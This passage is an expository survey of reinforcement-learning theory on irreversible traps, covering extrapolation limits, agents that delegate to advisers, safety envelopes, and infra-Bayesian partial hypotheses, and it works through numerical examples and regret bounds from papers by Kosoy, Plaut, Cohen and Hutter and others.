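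Large environments are more manageable when they are made of independent parts. Twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but if the objects do not interact, an agent can study them one at a time and has only 200 states to learn about. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a formal language that builds environments from independent parts and from slow processes that govern fast ones. The time an agent needs to compute the best policy then grows only moderately with the length of the description. But the language's basic building blocks are communicating environments, so it helps with planning in a large world but not yet with traps.

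The *informational hierarchy*, which runs from general facts about the world to particular ones, bears most directly on untried dangers. Suppose an agent meets many two-button panels, each with a lamp above one button. On most panels a mistake loses the agent one seed, but on one panel it is fatal. If the lamp always marks the good button or always marks the bad one, the agent can learn from one press on a non-fatal panel which button to press on the fatal one. The early, general level is safe to explore, and the agent can use what it learns there to predict the trap at the later, particular level.

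Kosoy hoped that hierarchies would also lead to guarantees that do not depend on trial and error. Most known guarantees say that the agent will do well only after many resets, or many full cycles of the environment's response. But an agent with a good model should be able to predict outcomes further ahead than it has observed.

### How far can a smooth curve take us?

In the 2018 discussion, Kosoy also suggested that the functions describing the world might often be *analytic*. Near every point, an analytic function equals a power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Anyone who knows such a function exactly on one interval can in principle work out its values wherever it extends. But a computer program may contain an instruction such as "if x is greater than 5, do something else", and no amount of testing with x below 5 will reveal it.

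Polynomials are the simplest case. Six exact values between −1 and 1 determine a polynomial of degree 5 everywhere, including at x = 10. But suppose that the fitted curve may be wrong by up to δ between −1 and 1. The largest error this allows further out is δ times the Chebyshev polynomial

T₅(x) = 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x,

which stays between −1 and 1 on the interval and grows as fast outside it as any such polynomial can. At x = 10 it equals 1,600,000 − 20,000 + 50 = 1,580,050.

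| Distance from the centre | Largest error, degree 5 | Largest error, degree 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.6 δ | 42 δ |
| 1.5 | 62 δ | 7,564 δ |
| 2 | 362 δ | 262,087 δ |
| 10 | 1.58 million δ | 5 trillion δ |

Averaging reduces random error only in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so offsetting a factor of 1.58 million takes about 2.5 trillion times as many measurements.

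Analytic functions in general are even worse, because they can imitate the "if" instruction almost perfectly. The function 1 + tanh(10(x − 5)) is below 10⁻³⁴ everywhere between −1 and 1, then climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 2 around x = 5. Knowing its exact values on the interval would reveal the later rise, but no instrument could distinguish them from zero. Analyticity therefore doesn't protect against traps unless the function satisfies some further condition.

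Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study conditions that are strong enough. These conditions require the function to stay bounded and analytic over a sufficiently large region of the complex numbers. In a version with one variable, suppose the function never exceeds 1 in size within a disc of radius 20. It could still fall by almost 0.5 between x = 1 and x = 10. But a cubic curve through four suitably placed measurements between −1 and 1, each accurate to a millionth, gives its value at x = 10 to within about 0.13. The function with the hidden cliff fails the condition because it becomes infinite at complex numbers very close to 5.

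With many variables, the condition sets a total limit on extrapolation, shared among them. A variable counts more toward the limit the further it is extrapolated and the more strongly the function depends on it. If the error is to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, doubling the range of every variable counts about 18 times as much as extending it by a tenth, and a tenfold extension counts about 2,850 times as much. In experiments on the weight of an aircraft wing and the flow of a fluid, Adcock and colleagues found that errors well outside the training range kept falling as the networks got more data, though more slowly than errors inside it.

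A drawback of strong conditions is that they may settle the question of safety by themselves. If the disc in the one-variable example has a radius of 200, the function cannot change by more than 0.05 between x = 1 and x = 10. Assuming so large a radius already rules out a cliff nearby and leaves little to learn from the measurements.

### Does the assumption restate the conclusion?

The same worry applies to hierarchies. In the lamp example, suppose the agent considers three hypotheses. It gives a probability of 50 per cent to the lamp marking the good button on every panel, 40 per cent to the lamp marking the bad button on every panel, and 10 per cent to the lamp marking the good button on non-fatal panels and the bad one on the fatal panel. Trying one non-fatal panel rules out the second hypothesis. The first and third make the same predictions on every non-fatal panel, so their odds stay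 at 5 to 1 however many the agent tries. If it then follows the lamp on the fatal panel, it has a one in six chance of dying.

Saying that the early level reveals the later trap amounts to saying that the third hypothesis is absent or extremely improbable. A class that contains both the first and third hypotheses is not learnable, but a theorist who removes the third for that reason has assumed the result that needed explaining. Kosoy acknowledged that her sequence of learners faces the same difficulty. She expected evolution to produce priors that are short, give the true environment a high probability and are approximately learnable, but natural selection cannot make approximate learnability possible in a world that lacks the necessary structure.

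The argument is no longer circular if there is a separate reason to reject the third hypothesis. Perhaps one factory wired all the panels from the same diagram, regardless of the size of the prize. This is a claim about panels rather than agents, and somebody could test it by opening a few cheap panels.

Like the claim about the wiring, an independent assumption should describe a single environment without mentioning an agent's beliefs or regret, and it should rule out some environments that would otherwise be possible. Theorists should then have to prove that the remaining class is learnable, and safe observations should be able to count against the assumption.

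### Assumptions that somebody could check

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that meets a series of situations, each described by n numbers. In each situation, the agent can do nothing and receive a reward of 0, or act and receive a reward that is never above 1 but may be hugely negative. They assume that the reward for acting is positive in one familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. If L = 2, the agent therefore knows, before acting in a situation at a distance of 3, that it cannot lose more than 6 there.

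The agent acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation and stops acting in any region where the results are clearly bad. The permitted distance grows slowly with the number of rounds, reaching about 14 for a million rounds. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero. If we ignore logarithmic factors and the situations too distant to try, halving the average regret takes about 8 times as many rounds when n = 1 and 4,096 times as many when n = 10. If every situation is extremely far from the familiar one, the assumption allows acting to be either good or disastrous, as on the two-button panel. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can then guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

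This assumption is only about the environment, and a sudden jump in familiar territory would refute it. But the agent must know L in advance, and a haystack close to catching fire would need an enormous L. The model also contains no permanent traps, because enough later rounds can outweigh any single loss.

Other recent work replaces closeness with assumptions about how causes combine. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) relies on low-rank structure, in which a few underlying factors determine a whole table of outcomes. In the simplest case, each outcome is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. If a reaction has a rate of 2 under normal conditions, 6 at a higher concentration and 10 at a higher temperature, this structure implies a rate of 30 with both changes, even if nobody has tried both together. Chemists could test the structure on combinations they know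 to be harmless. But it would mislead anyone who applied it to household bleach and ammonia, which people safely use separately but which release toxic gas when mixed.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses noise that affects the input to a process, not just the measurement of its output. A boiler set to 100 degrees may drift to 103, and its operators then learn a little about how it behaves at 103 without choosing that temperature. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) assumes that new cases differ from familiar ones by a minimal change, and its guarantees depend on how smooth the process is and how far the new case lies outside the familiar range.

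Checking any of these assumptions has a limit, which Aguilar and colleagues make exact. Suppose two possible laws differ by a typical amount ε over the safe range, and each of n measurements has random noise of size σ. For any test, there is at least one of the two laws that it identifies correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, this is 52 per cent for 100 measurements and 69 per cent for 10,000. A million measurements could settle that case, but no feasible number would reveal a difference of 10⁻³⁴. Observations just beyond the safe range help if the two laws start to diverge steadily there. They give little warning of a cliff like the one at x = 5, since that function is still below 0.0001 at x = 4.5.

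People therefore have to judge such assumptions partly by how well they have held up when someone later tested them beyond the original observations. The assumption that physical laws are uniform has an exceptionally good record. For example, hydrogen in galaxies billions of light years away produces the same pattern of wavelengths as hydrogen on Earth, once astronomers allow for the expansion of space. But to explain human foresight this way, a theorem would have to start from uniform, local laws and show that an agent with limited computing power recognises a permanent trap in time to avoid it. The recent results prove something narrower, about predicting functions or about losses that later gains can outweigh.

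## What can be guaranteed to an agent that starts with advice or known safe actions?

Theorists can prove more about permanent traps if the agent can ask someone who already knows where the traps are. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, an agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent observes the action and its result. Kosoy had in mind tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where people know a lot about the dangers but cannot easily formally specify everything they know.

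### When to hand over a decision

The adviser doesn't have to be very good at the task. Kosoy requires only that it never takes an action that is a trap and that, in every state, it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some ε greater than zero. This ε can be small.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the adviser would behave in it. Like a posterior sampler, it draws a hypothesis every T steps and plans to follow that hypothesis's best policy. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't be a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. It then updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

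On the two-button panel, an adviser who meets Kosoy's condition can press only A in environment X and only B in environment Y. Suppose the agent draws X and wants to press A. The adviser would never press A under Y, so the agent delegates. If the adviser presses A, the agent can rule out Y. The agent has zero regret in both environments and asks for help once. The impossibility proof no longer applies because the adviser acts differently in X and Y, which gives the agent the same information as the lamp above the good button. If the adviser might be wrong about the buttons, the agent faces the original problem again.

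Delegation also fixes the failure of posterior sampling in the nuclear war example, where the agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that war is beneficial, and eventually samples it and acts on it. The delegating agent samples that hypothesis just as often, but then asks the adviser, because the adviser would never start a war if the other hypothesis were true. If war were beneficial, the adviser would start one with a probability above ε, so each peaceful answer is evidence against that hypothesis. With ε = 0.1, sixteen peaceful answers reduce its probability from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent.

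The agent can end up doing much better than its adviser. Suppose a feeder has one lever that always gives half a portion, another that always gives a full portion, and a third that jams the machine permanently. The adviser knows which is which, but uses the half-portion lever 98 per cent of the time and the full-portion lever 2 per cent of the time. An agent that always delegated would average 0.51 of a portion per step. Kosoy's agent delegates about 50 times on average before it sees the adviser use the full-portion lever, then uses that lever itself. Over 10,000 steps, it loses only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the attainable value.

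In general, if the N hypotheses start out equally probable, the agent's average regret over them is at most a constant times

ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + m).

Here m is the number of actions, and τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. The four terms cover, in order, the risk of dropping the true hypothesis, recoverable mistakes, reward lost by drawing wrong hypotheses, and losses from delegating. A low threshold η makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis but makes it delegate more often. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

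The number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), because the agent delegates only when the adviser's choice is likely to be informative. On average, each delegation supplies at least an amount of information roughly proportional to ηε, and the agent lacks only ln N units at the start. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on regret halves and the number of delegations about doubles, so the share of time the agent spends delegating falls to about an eighth of what it was.

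The bound gets worse quickly as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. In its worst-case form, doubling N multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and offsetting that requires a horizon about 64 times as long. The proof also covers only finitely many states and requires setting η and T in advance for a particular horizon.

### Advice about similar situations

An agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about each of them. But a doctor never sees exactly the same patient twice, so advice is useful only if it carries over to other cases. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that meets T situations in turn, each described by n numbers. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks a mentor for advice. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that situation, so the product of all the payoffs is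 the probability of surviving to the end. The agent never sees these payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*. Let π(x) be the adviser's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the payoff for taking action a there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

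An agent that copies the adviser's action from a situation at a distance of 0.01 from its own therefore adds at most 0.01 × L to its risk of catastrophe.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the adviser is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and the agent can't work out which is which from what it learned in other sections. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the risky action has an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe each time it is taken. But an agent that faces a million situations spread evenly over the line, and asks 1,000 times, has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of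 them, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

So the adviser's rule must not vary too freely. It is enough for the agent to know a class of rules that contains the adviser's and would be learnable if no mistake were harmful. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite *VC dimension* and the situations are not too concentrated on a few awkward cases. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which rules in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. It is 1 for rules of the form "operate if the number is below c", because no such rule gives no for a smaller number and yes for a larger one.

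Under these conditions, the agent can ask the adviser for help at random times and use the answers to judge which rules in the class fit the adviser, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It can also ask before taking an action if its situation is far from every one in which it has seen the adviser take that action, which limits the harm from each mistake. With both methods, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's survival probability over T rounds is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) below the adviser's, and it asks for help about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times. For n = 1 and a million rounds, that is a gap of at most 1 percentage point and about 100,000 requests.

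### High reward as well as survival

An agent could survive and still achieve nothing, so this first result left open whether asking for help also leads to high reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it does in Markov decision processes that have permanent traps and infinitely many states. They measure regret by comparing the agent with an adviser who starts in the same state and acts independently. If the adviser reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret grows by the full difference in reward at every later step. The lenient standards would not count this loss, because they take past mistakes as given.

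Local generalization now also applies to transitions between states. If the agent uses the adviser's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The regret and the number of requests then both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants, so both shrink towards zero as a fraction of T.

A rough calculation with n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps shows why, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent asks at about 32,000 random times, and afterwards chooses a different action from the adviser's about 32 times. It also asks whenever it is more than 0.001 away from every state where it has seen the adviser take the action it is planning. Each of the 32 errors therefore has at most a 0.001 probability of sending the agent somewhere the adviser's action would not have, so the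 total probability is at most about 3 per cent. Even if the agent gets no reward after that happens, its expected loss is at most about 3 per cent of the million rewards.

The next table shows how these rates depend on n, the number of values that describe a situation. The percentages apply to both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its average regret.

| n | A million steps | A trillion steps | Extra steps needed to halve the share |
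|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 16 times as many |
| 3 | 18 per cent | 3 per cent | 256 times as many |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 28 per cent | About 4 million times as many |

With ten numbers (n = 10), the agent still asks for help more than a quarter of the time after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow only slightly more slowly than T when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could improve them a lot.

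The guarantee depends heavily on how distance is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would not count them as similar. The agent needs accurate distances to earlier cases, though it doesn't need to see that description or know L. Whoever supplies those distances must place dangerous cases far from safe ones that look like them, which requires already knowing a lot about where the traps are.

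### A pessimist with an adviser

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) can consider all computable environments, as AIXI does, and needs neither a short list of hypotheses nor a measure of distance. It selects environments in order of their current probability, highest first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the selected environments.

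Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it too can hand decisions to an adviser. It draws one environment and one model of the adviser from its beliefs, then calculates what that adviser would achieve in that environment. It hands over the decision if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, as on the two-button panel when X and Y are equally probable. If the agent is already 99 per cent sure of X and β = 0.95, it keeps only X and presses A without asking the adviser. With β = 0.999, it keeps both environments and asks.

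In the limit, this agent does at least as well as its adviser would from whatever situation the agent has reached, and the probability that it asks for advice goes to zero. It can also do better than the adviser. For example, if the adviser chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour the better one.

This comparison ignores earlier disasters, but a second theorem limits those. Take any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. For the true environment, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward ever after. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can separate the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true environment's probability. As long as the twin is among the environments the agent has kept, causing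 the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or hands over. If w is the prior probability of the true environment, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

This twin is much like the punishing environment that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI do nothing. Their result was a sign of a bad prior, but here the twin protects the agent from disasters that nobody has described to it. This protection requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1/2 and c is 1/1,000, β = 0.99 gives a bound of 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A bound of 1 per cent requires β = 0.999995. The same reasoning applies to unprecedented events that people would welcome, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably also leave something like the first Moon landing to its adviser.

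The three approaches make different trade-offs.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, sequel | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands on the adviser | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | None, but the agent is only as safe as the adviser | None for reward, but must not cause the feared event |
| How advice carries over | A finite list of hypotheses | Distance between situations | Beliefs about all computable environments |
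| Agent does nearly as well as | The best policy | The adviser | The adviser |
| Rate | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) on average | None, only a limit |

Cohen and Hutter say that no finite performance bounds are known for environments as general as theirs, apart from bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. No one can run their agent except with a very simple set of environments.

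### Safe actions instead of an adviser

An agent may not need an adviser if it starts out knowing that some actions are safe. Kosoy has sketched a procedure for this case, called the *expanding safety envelope*. Under each hypothesis, every state has a set of actions that contains no traps and at least one action that is optimal for a patient agent. In a given state, the envelope consists of the actions that are in this set under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible.

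The agent chooses at random among the actions in the envelope. After a while it settles into a group of states that it keeps revisiting, where it learns what the permitted actions do and drops the hypotheses that don't fit what it observes. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be safe under all of them, so it recomputes the envelope and explores again. The process ends when the agent has found enough safe actions for an optimal policy, or when the envelope stops growing. If the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, the procedure fails.

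For example, suppose a machine has three states: dark, lit and wrecked. It starts dark and has two buttons, A and B, and a test switch. In environment X, each press of A gives a reward of 1, and pressing B wrecks the machine permanently. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. The test switch gives no reward, but it turns on a lamp in X and does nothing in Y. The lamp doesn't affect what the buttons do.

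At first the envelope contains only the test switch, because A is a trap in Y and B is a trap in X. The agent flips the switch. If the lamp comes on, the environment is X, so the envelope grows to include A, and the agent can press A from then on. If the lamp stays off, the agent presses B instead. Either way it loses one step, for a regret of 1 − γ. The class containing both environments is therefore learnable, even though each contains a trap and the agent can't tell them apart at the start.

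Now suppose the switch turns on the lamp in both environments. The envelope still contains the switch, but the agent learns nothing from the test, so the envelope never grows. An agent that stays inside it gets no reward. A Bayes-optimal agent that thought X and Y equally likely would press one of the buttons and expect a reward of 0.5 per step. Staying safe would be better only if the switch gave a reward of more than 0.5 per step.

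One far-fetched hypothesis can also remove a harmless test from the envelope. If we add a third environment in which the test switch wrecks the machine and everything else is as in X, the switch is no longer safe under every hypothesis, however improbable the new environment is. The agent then has no allowed action. This is a stricter form of Bayesian paranoia. The agent could drop improbable hypotheses, as Kosoy's delegating agent does, but it would then run a small risk of dropping the true one.

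The envelope is attractive mainly because we can check in advance whether it will work. Deciding whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard, but according to Kosoy, deciding whether the envelope procedure succeeds for a given prior takes only polynomial time in the number of states and hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the checker tracks the groups of states in which the agent might settle, and there are never more groups than states. Some learnable priors may still fail the check, since an agent might need to choose its experiments more cleverly than at random.

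Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold for priors that pass, and whether an efficient method can find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes. Finding that set would deal with the far-fetched third environment, but Kosoy suspected that only an approximate solution is feasible. If the truth lay outside the set, an agent relying on it might fall into one trap, and should then at least try to avoid further ones.

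The envelope follows Kosoy's rule of being optimistic only about uncertainty that can be resolved without risking a large loss. UCRL2 is optimistic even when the possible loss is large, so it would press an untried button on the machine. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic even when the possible loss is small. Without an adviser, it would not test the right lever on a feeder that might dispense more or less food, where a mistake would lose it half a portion. Kosoy thought the distinction between small and large losses might also help where every mistake is recoverable but some are very harmful. An agent could treat the most harmful mistakes like traps, and its guarantee would then no longer depend on the worst mistake it could make.

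### Who advised the first adviser?

Each theorem about advice assumes that somebody already has the relevant knowledge. Children can rely on their parents, who learned about many dangers from their own parents, but humanity as a whole has no such adviser.

The theorems help explain how knowledge of a trap can protect people who don't have it themselves. When governments restricted CFCs, they relied on chemists to understand the chemistry of chlorine, much as a delegating agent relies on its adviser. Kosoy's bound shows that a learner in this position may need to ask only rarely, and can eventually do better than the people it asks. But the bound doesn't apply to the first chemists who recognised the danger, because they had no adviser.

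An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation can sometimes manage without an answer by leaving things as they are. Biologists recommend roughly this for mirror bacteria. It works less well once the danger is part of ordinary life, as it was by 1974, when leaving things as they were meant continuing to release CFCs.

Some advice is older than language, such as the impulse to step back from a cliff edge. Natural selection could produce this impulse only because each fall killed one individual and left the rest of the population alive. The advice ultimately comes from learners that had no adviser and fell into traps, but were numerous and scattered enough for the population to survive. The theorems about advice therefore still depend on the world having been forgiving when somebody first learned about the danger. For dangers that threaten everybody at once, that learning may not have happened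 yet.

The safety envelope fits humanity's position better because it requires no adviser. Laboratory chemistry was a permitted action, and its results ruled out hypotheses about the stratosphere. Plaut and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone who recovers from serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food, though they note that their own model doesn't capture it. In both cases the safe experience was informative because the same chemistry or bacteria also caused the greater danger. The envelope procedure can use such a connection if the prior contains it, but in a world where small accidents shared no causes with large ones, the procedure would still work correctly and the agent would learn nothing.

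## What must a rigorous definition of intelligence contain?

A definition of intelligence must do more than account for traps, because agents can also fail where every mistake is reversible. It must set a standard that some agent could meet. It must also cover agents that cannot model the whole world, have limited computing power or cannot tell us their goals.

### Random secrets

Kosoy uses a password game to show that a natural guarantee is too strong even without traps. An agent faces a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and a secret password of n + 1 bits. After n + 1 key presses, the terminal either unlocks or clears the entry so that the agent can try again. While it is unlocked, it gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent presses 0. Otherwise the reward is 0.

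Someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n + 1 steps, so the diameter is small. The game also has a short description, about n bits, because the rules are simple and the password takes up most of the length. One might therefore hope for a guarantee of the form

regret after T steps ≤ K^α × D^β × T^δ,

where K is the description length, D is the diameter, α and β are constants, and δ is a constant below 1. An agent with this guarantee would learn quickly wherever there was little to learn and it was easy to get around.

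But the agent can only guess. There are 2^(n+1) passwords, so finding the right one takes about 2ⁿ attempts on average. For a 20-bit password, that is about 524,000 attempts, or 10 million steps. Suppose α and β are 1 and δ is 1/2. With K and D both about 20, the bound is 400√T, so after 640,000 steps the agent should have lost at most half the available reward. By then it has made 32,000 attempts and has a 3 per cent chance of having found the password, so its expected loss is about 97 per cent. With other constants, the contradiction still appears for long enough passwords, since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. UCRL2's bound avoids the contradiction because it also grows with the number of states, and the terminal has about a million states, one for nearly every partial entry.

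Failing to guess a random code is not a sign of stupidity, so Kosoy proposes separating the structured information in an environment from pure randomness. The idea comes from *algorithmic statistics*, which describes an object in two parts, a program and an input to it. The program must halt on every input, and the two parts together must be almost as short as the shortest description of the object. The length of the shortest such program is the object's *sophistication*. In the terminal example, the program contains the rules and reads the random password from its input, so a longer password adds almost nothing to the sophistication. But a short program can generate a password of forty ones without any random input, and a sensible agent would soon try it.

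If P is the structured information and R the random information, both in bits, the guarantee might take the form

regret ≤ P^α × 2^(ηR) × D^β × T^δ,

with η as another constant. An agent would then have to discover the rules of the terminal fairly quickly, but it could take exponentially long to guess the password. This also gives theorists a reason to count some uncertainty as chance in the world and the rest as the agent's ignorance, where otherwise they could draw the line wherever they liked.

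No one has proved such a bound. The definition of sophistication also ignores running time. Suppose the password records who would win, with perfect play, from each of forty chess positions. A short program could compute the password by searching every possible game, so it contains no randomness, but no real agent could finish the search.

### A world larger than the agent

Most of the guarantees discussed so far assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can't normally meet this condition, because an exact model of the world would be far larger than the agent. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

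Other agents are hard to model even in a small world. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in H (a learner for H) may not itself belong to H. If Alice uses a learner outside H, Bob has no correct hypothesis about her. Enlarging H to include her strategy may not help, because a learner for the larger class may lie outside that class too. Finding a natural class that contains its own learner is called the *grain of truth problem*. One partial solution gives every agent the same imaginary device for answering questions about programs, but this requires coordinating the design of all the agents.

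*Infra-Bayesianism* deals with this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a remedy for priors that leave out the truth. In episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Kosoy explained that it borrows from imprecise probability, a theory used mostly by decision theorists and economists, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can use fixed probabilities to describe fairly well how objects move when it pushes them, but it can only specify a range of possible behaviour for the people in the house.

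The agent judges each policy by its worst case over the environments that a hypothesis allows. Suppose a bird's hypothesis about a feeder allows two environments, E and F, and gives no probabilities for them. The table shows the average portions per step.

| Policy | In E | In F | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always right | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Right with probability 2/9, otherwise left | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

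A Bayesian bird that thinks E and F equally likely always steps right, which gives it an expected 0.55, but only 0.20 if E is the true environment. An infra-Bayesian bird randomises between the levers and gets an expected 0.51 in either environment, provided nothing in the feeder can predict its random choices. Adding mixtures of E and F to the set, as the theory requires, doesn't change the worst case, because a policy's value in a mixture lies between its values in E and F.

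An infra-Bayesian learner has many such hypotheses and has to find out which are true. Its regret is measured against the best guarantee that the true hypothesis allows, here 0.51, rather than against the best policy for the exact environment, which would get 0.60 in E or 0.90 in F. This lower standard makes learning possible when no hypothesis describes the world completely.

The agent needn't stay pessimistic, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will do at least about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the bird also considers the hypothesis that the right lever yields at least 0.80, and that hypothesis is true, the bird will eventually get about 0.80 or more.

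This solves the grain of truth problem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Alice and Bob each show a coin, and Alice wins if the coins match. Each can assume the other might do anything and toss their own coin, which wins half the time on average without a correct theory of the other player. But if Alice and Bob are trying to meet at one of two cafés, choosing by coin toss guarantees Alice only an even chance of finding Bob. To do better, she needs a hypothesis about where Bob will go.

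### Results since 2024

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a learning algorithm for bandit problems in which each hypothesis only partly specifies an action's results. For a large class of these problems, the algorithm's regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds.

Appel and Kosoy then studied which classes of partial hypotheses an agent can learn. They measure how much reward an agent could lose to hypotheses that its actions don't help it distinguish from its current predictions. This possible loss depends on ε, which is roughly how closely a hypothesis must match those predictions to count. If the loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough predictions, its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

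Making good predictions is harder with partial hypotheses, because a prediction can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too high every time. Suppose an action's reward is at least 0.7 under the true hypothesis, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. Appel and Kosoy's method works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the predicted reward is too high. The method keeps the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning indefinitely. This limits both predictions that contradict the true hypothesis and predictions that are too high.

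For tasks that have few states and are divided into episodes, halving the average regret takes about four times as many episodes under the new bound, and about eight times as many under the best earlier one. But the new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a narrower problem. The learner chooses an action, which is a point in a ball, and then sees an outcome, which is a point in another ball. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy, and nature may choose any outcome distribution that fits. For example, a gardener's hypothesis might fix the total yield of two flower beds for each amount of water, but not each bed's share.

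In the simplest version of their method, the learner repeats the same action many times and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It starts with a very small set of outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges the set whenever an average falls outside it. If the set contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best worst case. The learner may never discover every possible outcome, but outcomes that never occur can't hurt it.

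This version has regret of about T^(2/3). A refined version runs in polynomial time and achieves regret of about √T, which no learner can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. However, Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

These results answer part of a critical review that David Matolcsi wrote in 2023, after studying infra-Bayesianism for about three months. He thought it improved on classical theory when the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses, though he could not tell by how much. He found many definitions and conjectures but very few proven advantages over AIXI. He also considered traps AIXI's most serious weakness, and noted that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to handle them. That criticism still holds, because in the newer results the true hypothesis offers the same guarantee in every round or episode, whatever the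 agent did before, so no mistake can ruin the agent's future.

### Bounds that depend on distance

Theorists can also keep ordinary hypotheses and allow more regret when all of them are wrong. If d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis, such a bound has the form

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + d × T.

With d = 0.02, an agent may lose 2 per cent of a reward per step for ever. That would often be good enough, and the bound does not require a new kind of hypothesis.

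Keeping d small is difficult. Appel and Kosoy note that these bounds typically require a hypothesis to be accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside some region. A map that is perfect within a city but wrong about the surrounding countryside could count as very far from the truth, even for someone who never leaves the city. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could describe the city and leave the countryside unspecified.

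The two approaches are compatible. Kosoy has sketched how to translate distance bounds into infra-Bayesian terms, by letting nature depart from a hypothesis with a penalty equal to the distance. Another possibility is to use a simplicity prior. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that a predictor based on such a prior can learn a computable pattern within a sequence, such as every second bit being 0, even if no program could generate the rest.

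### A prior that an agent can afford

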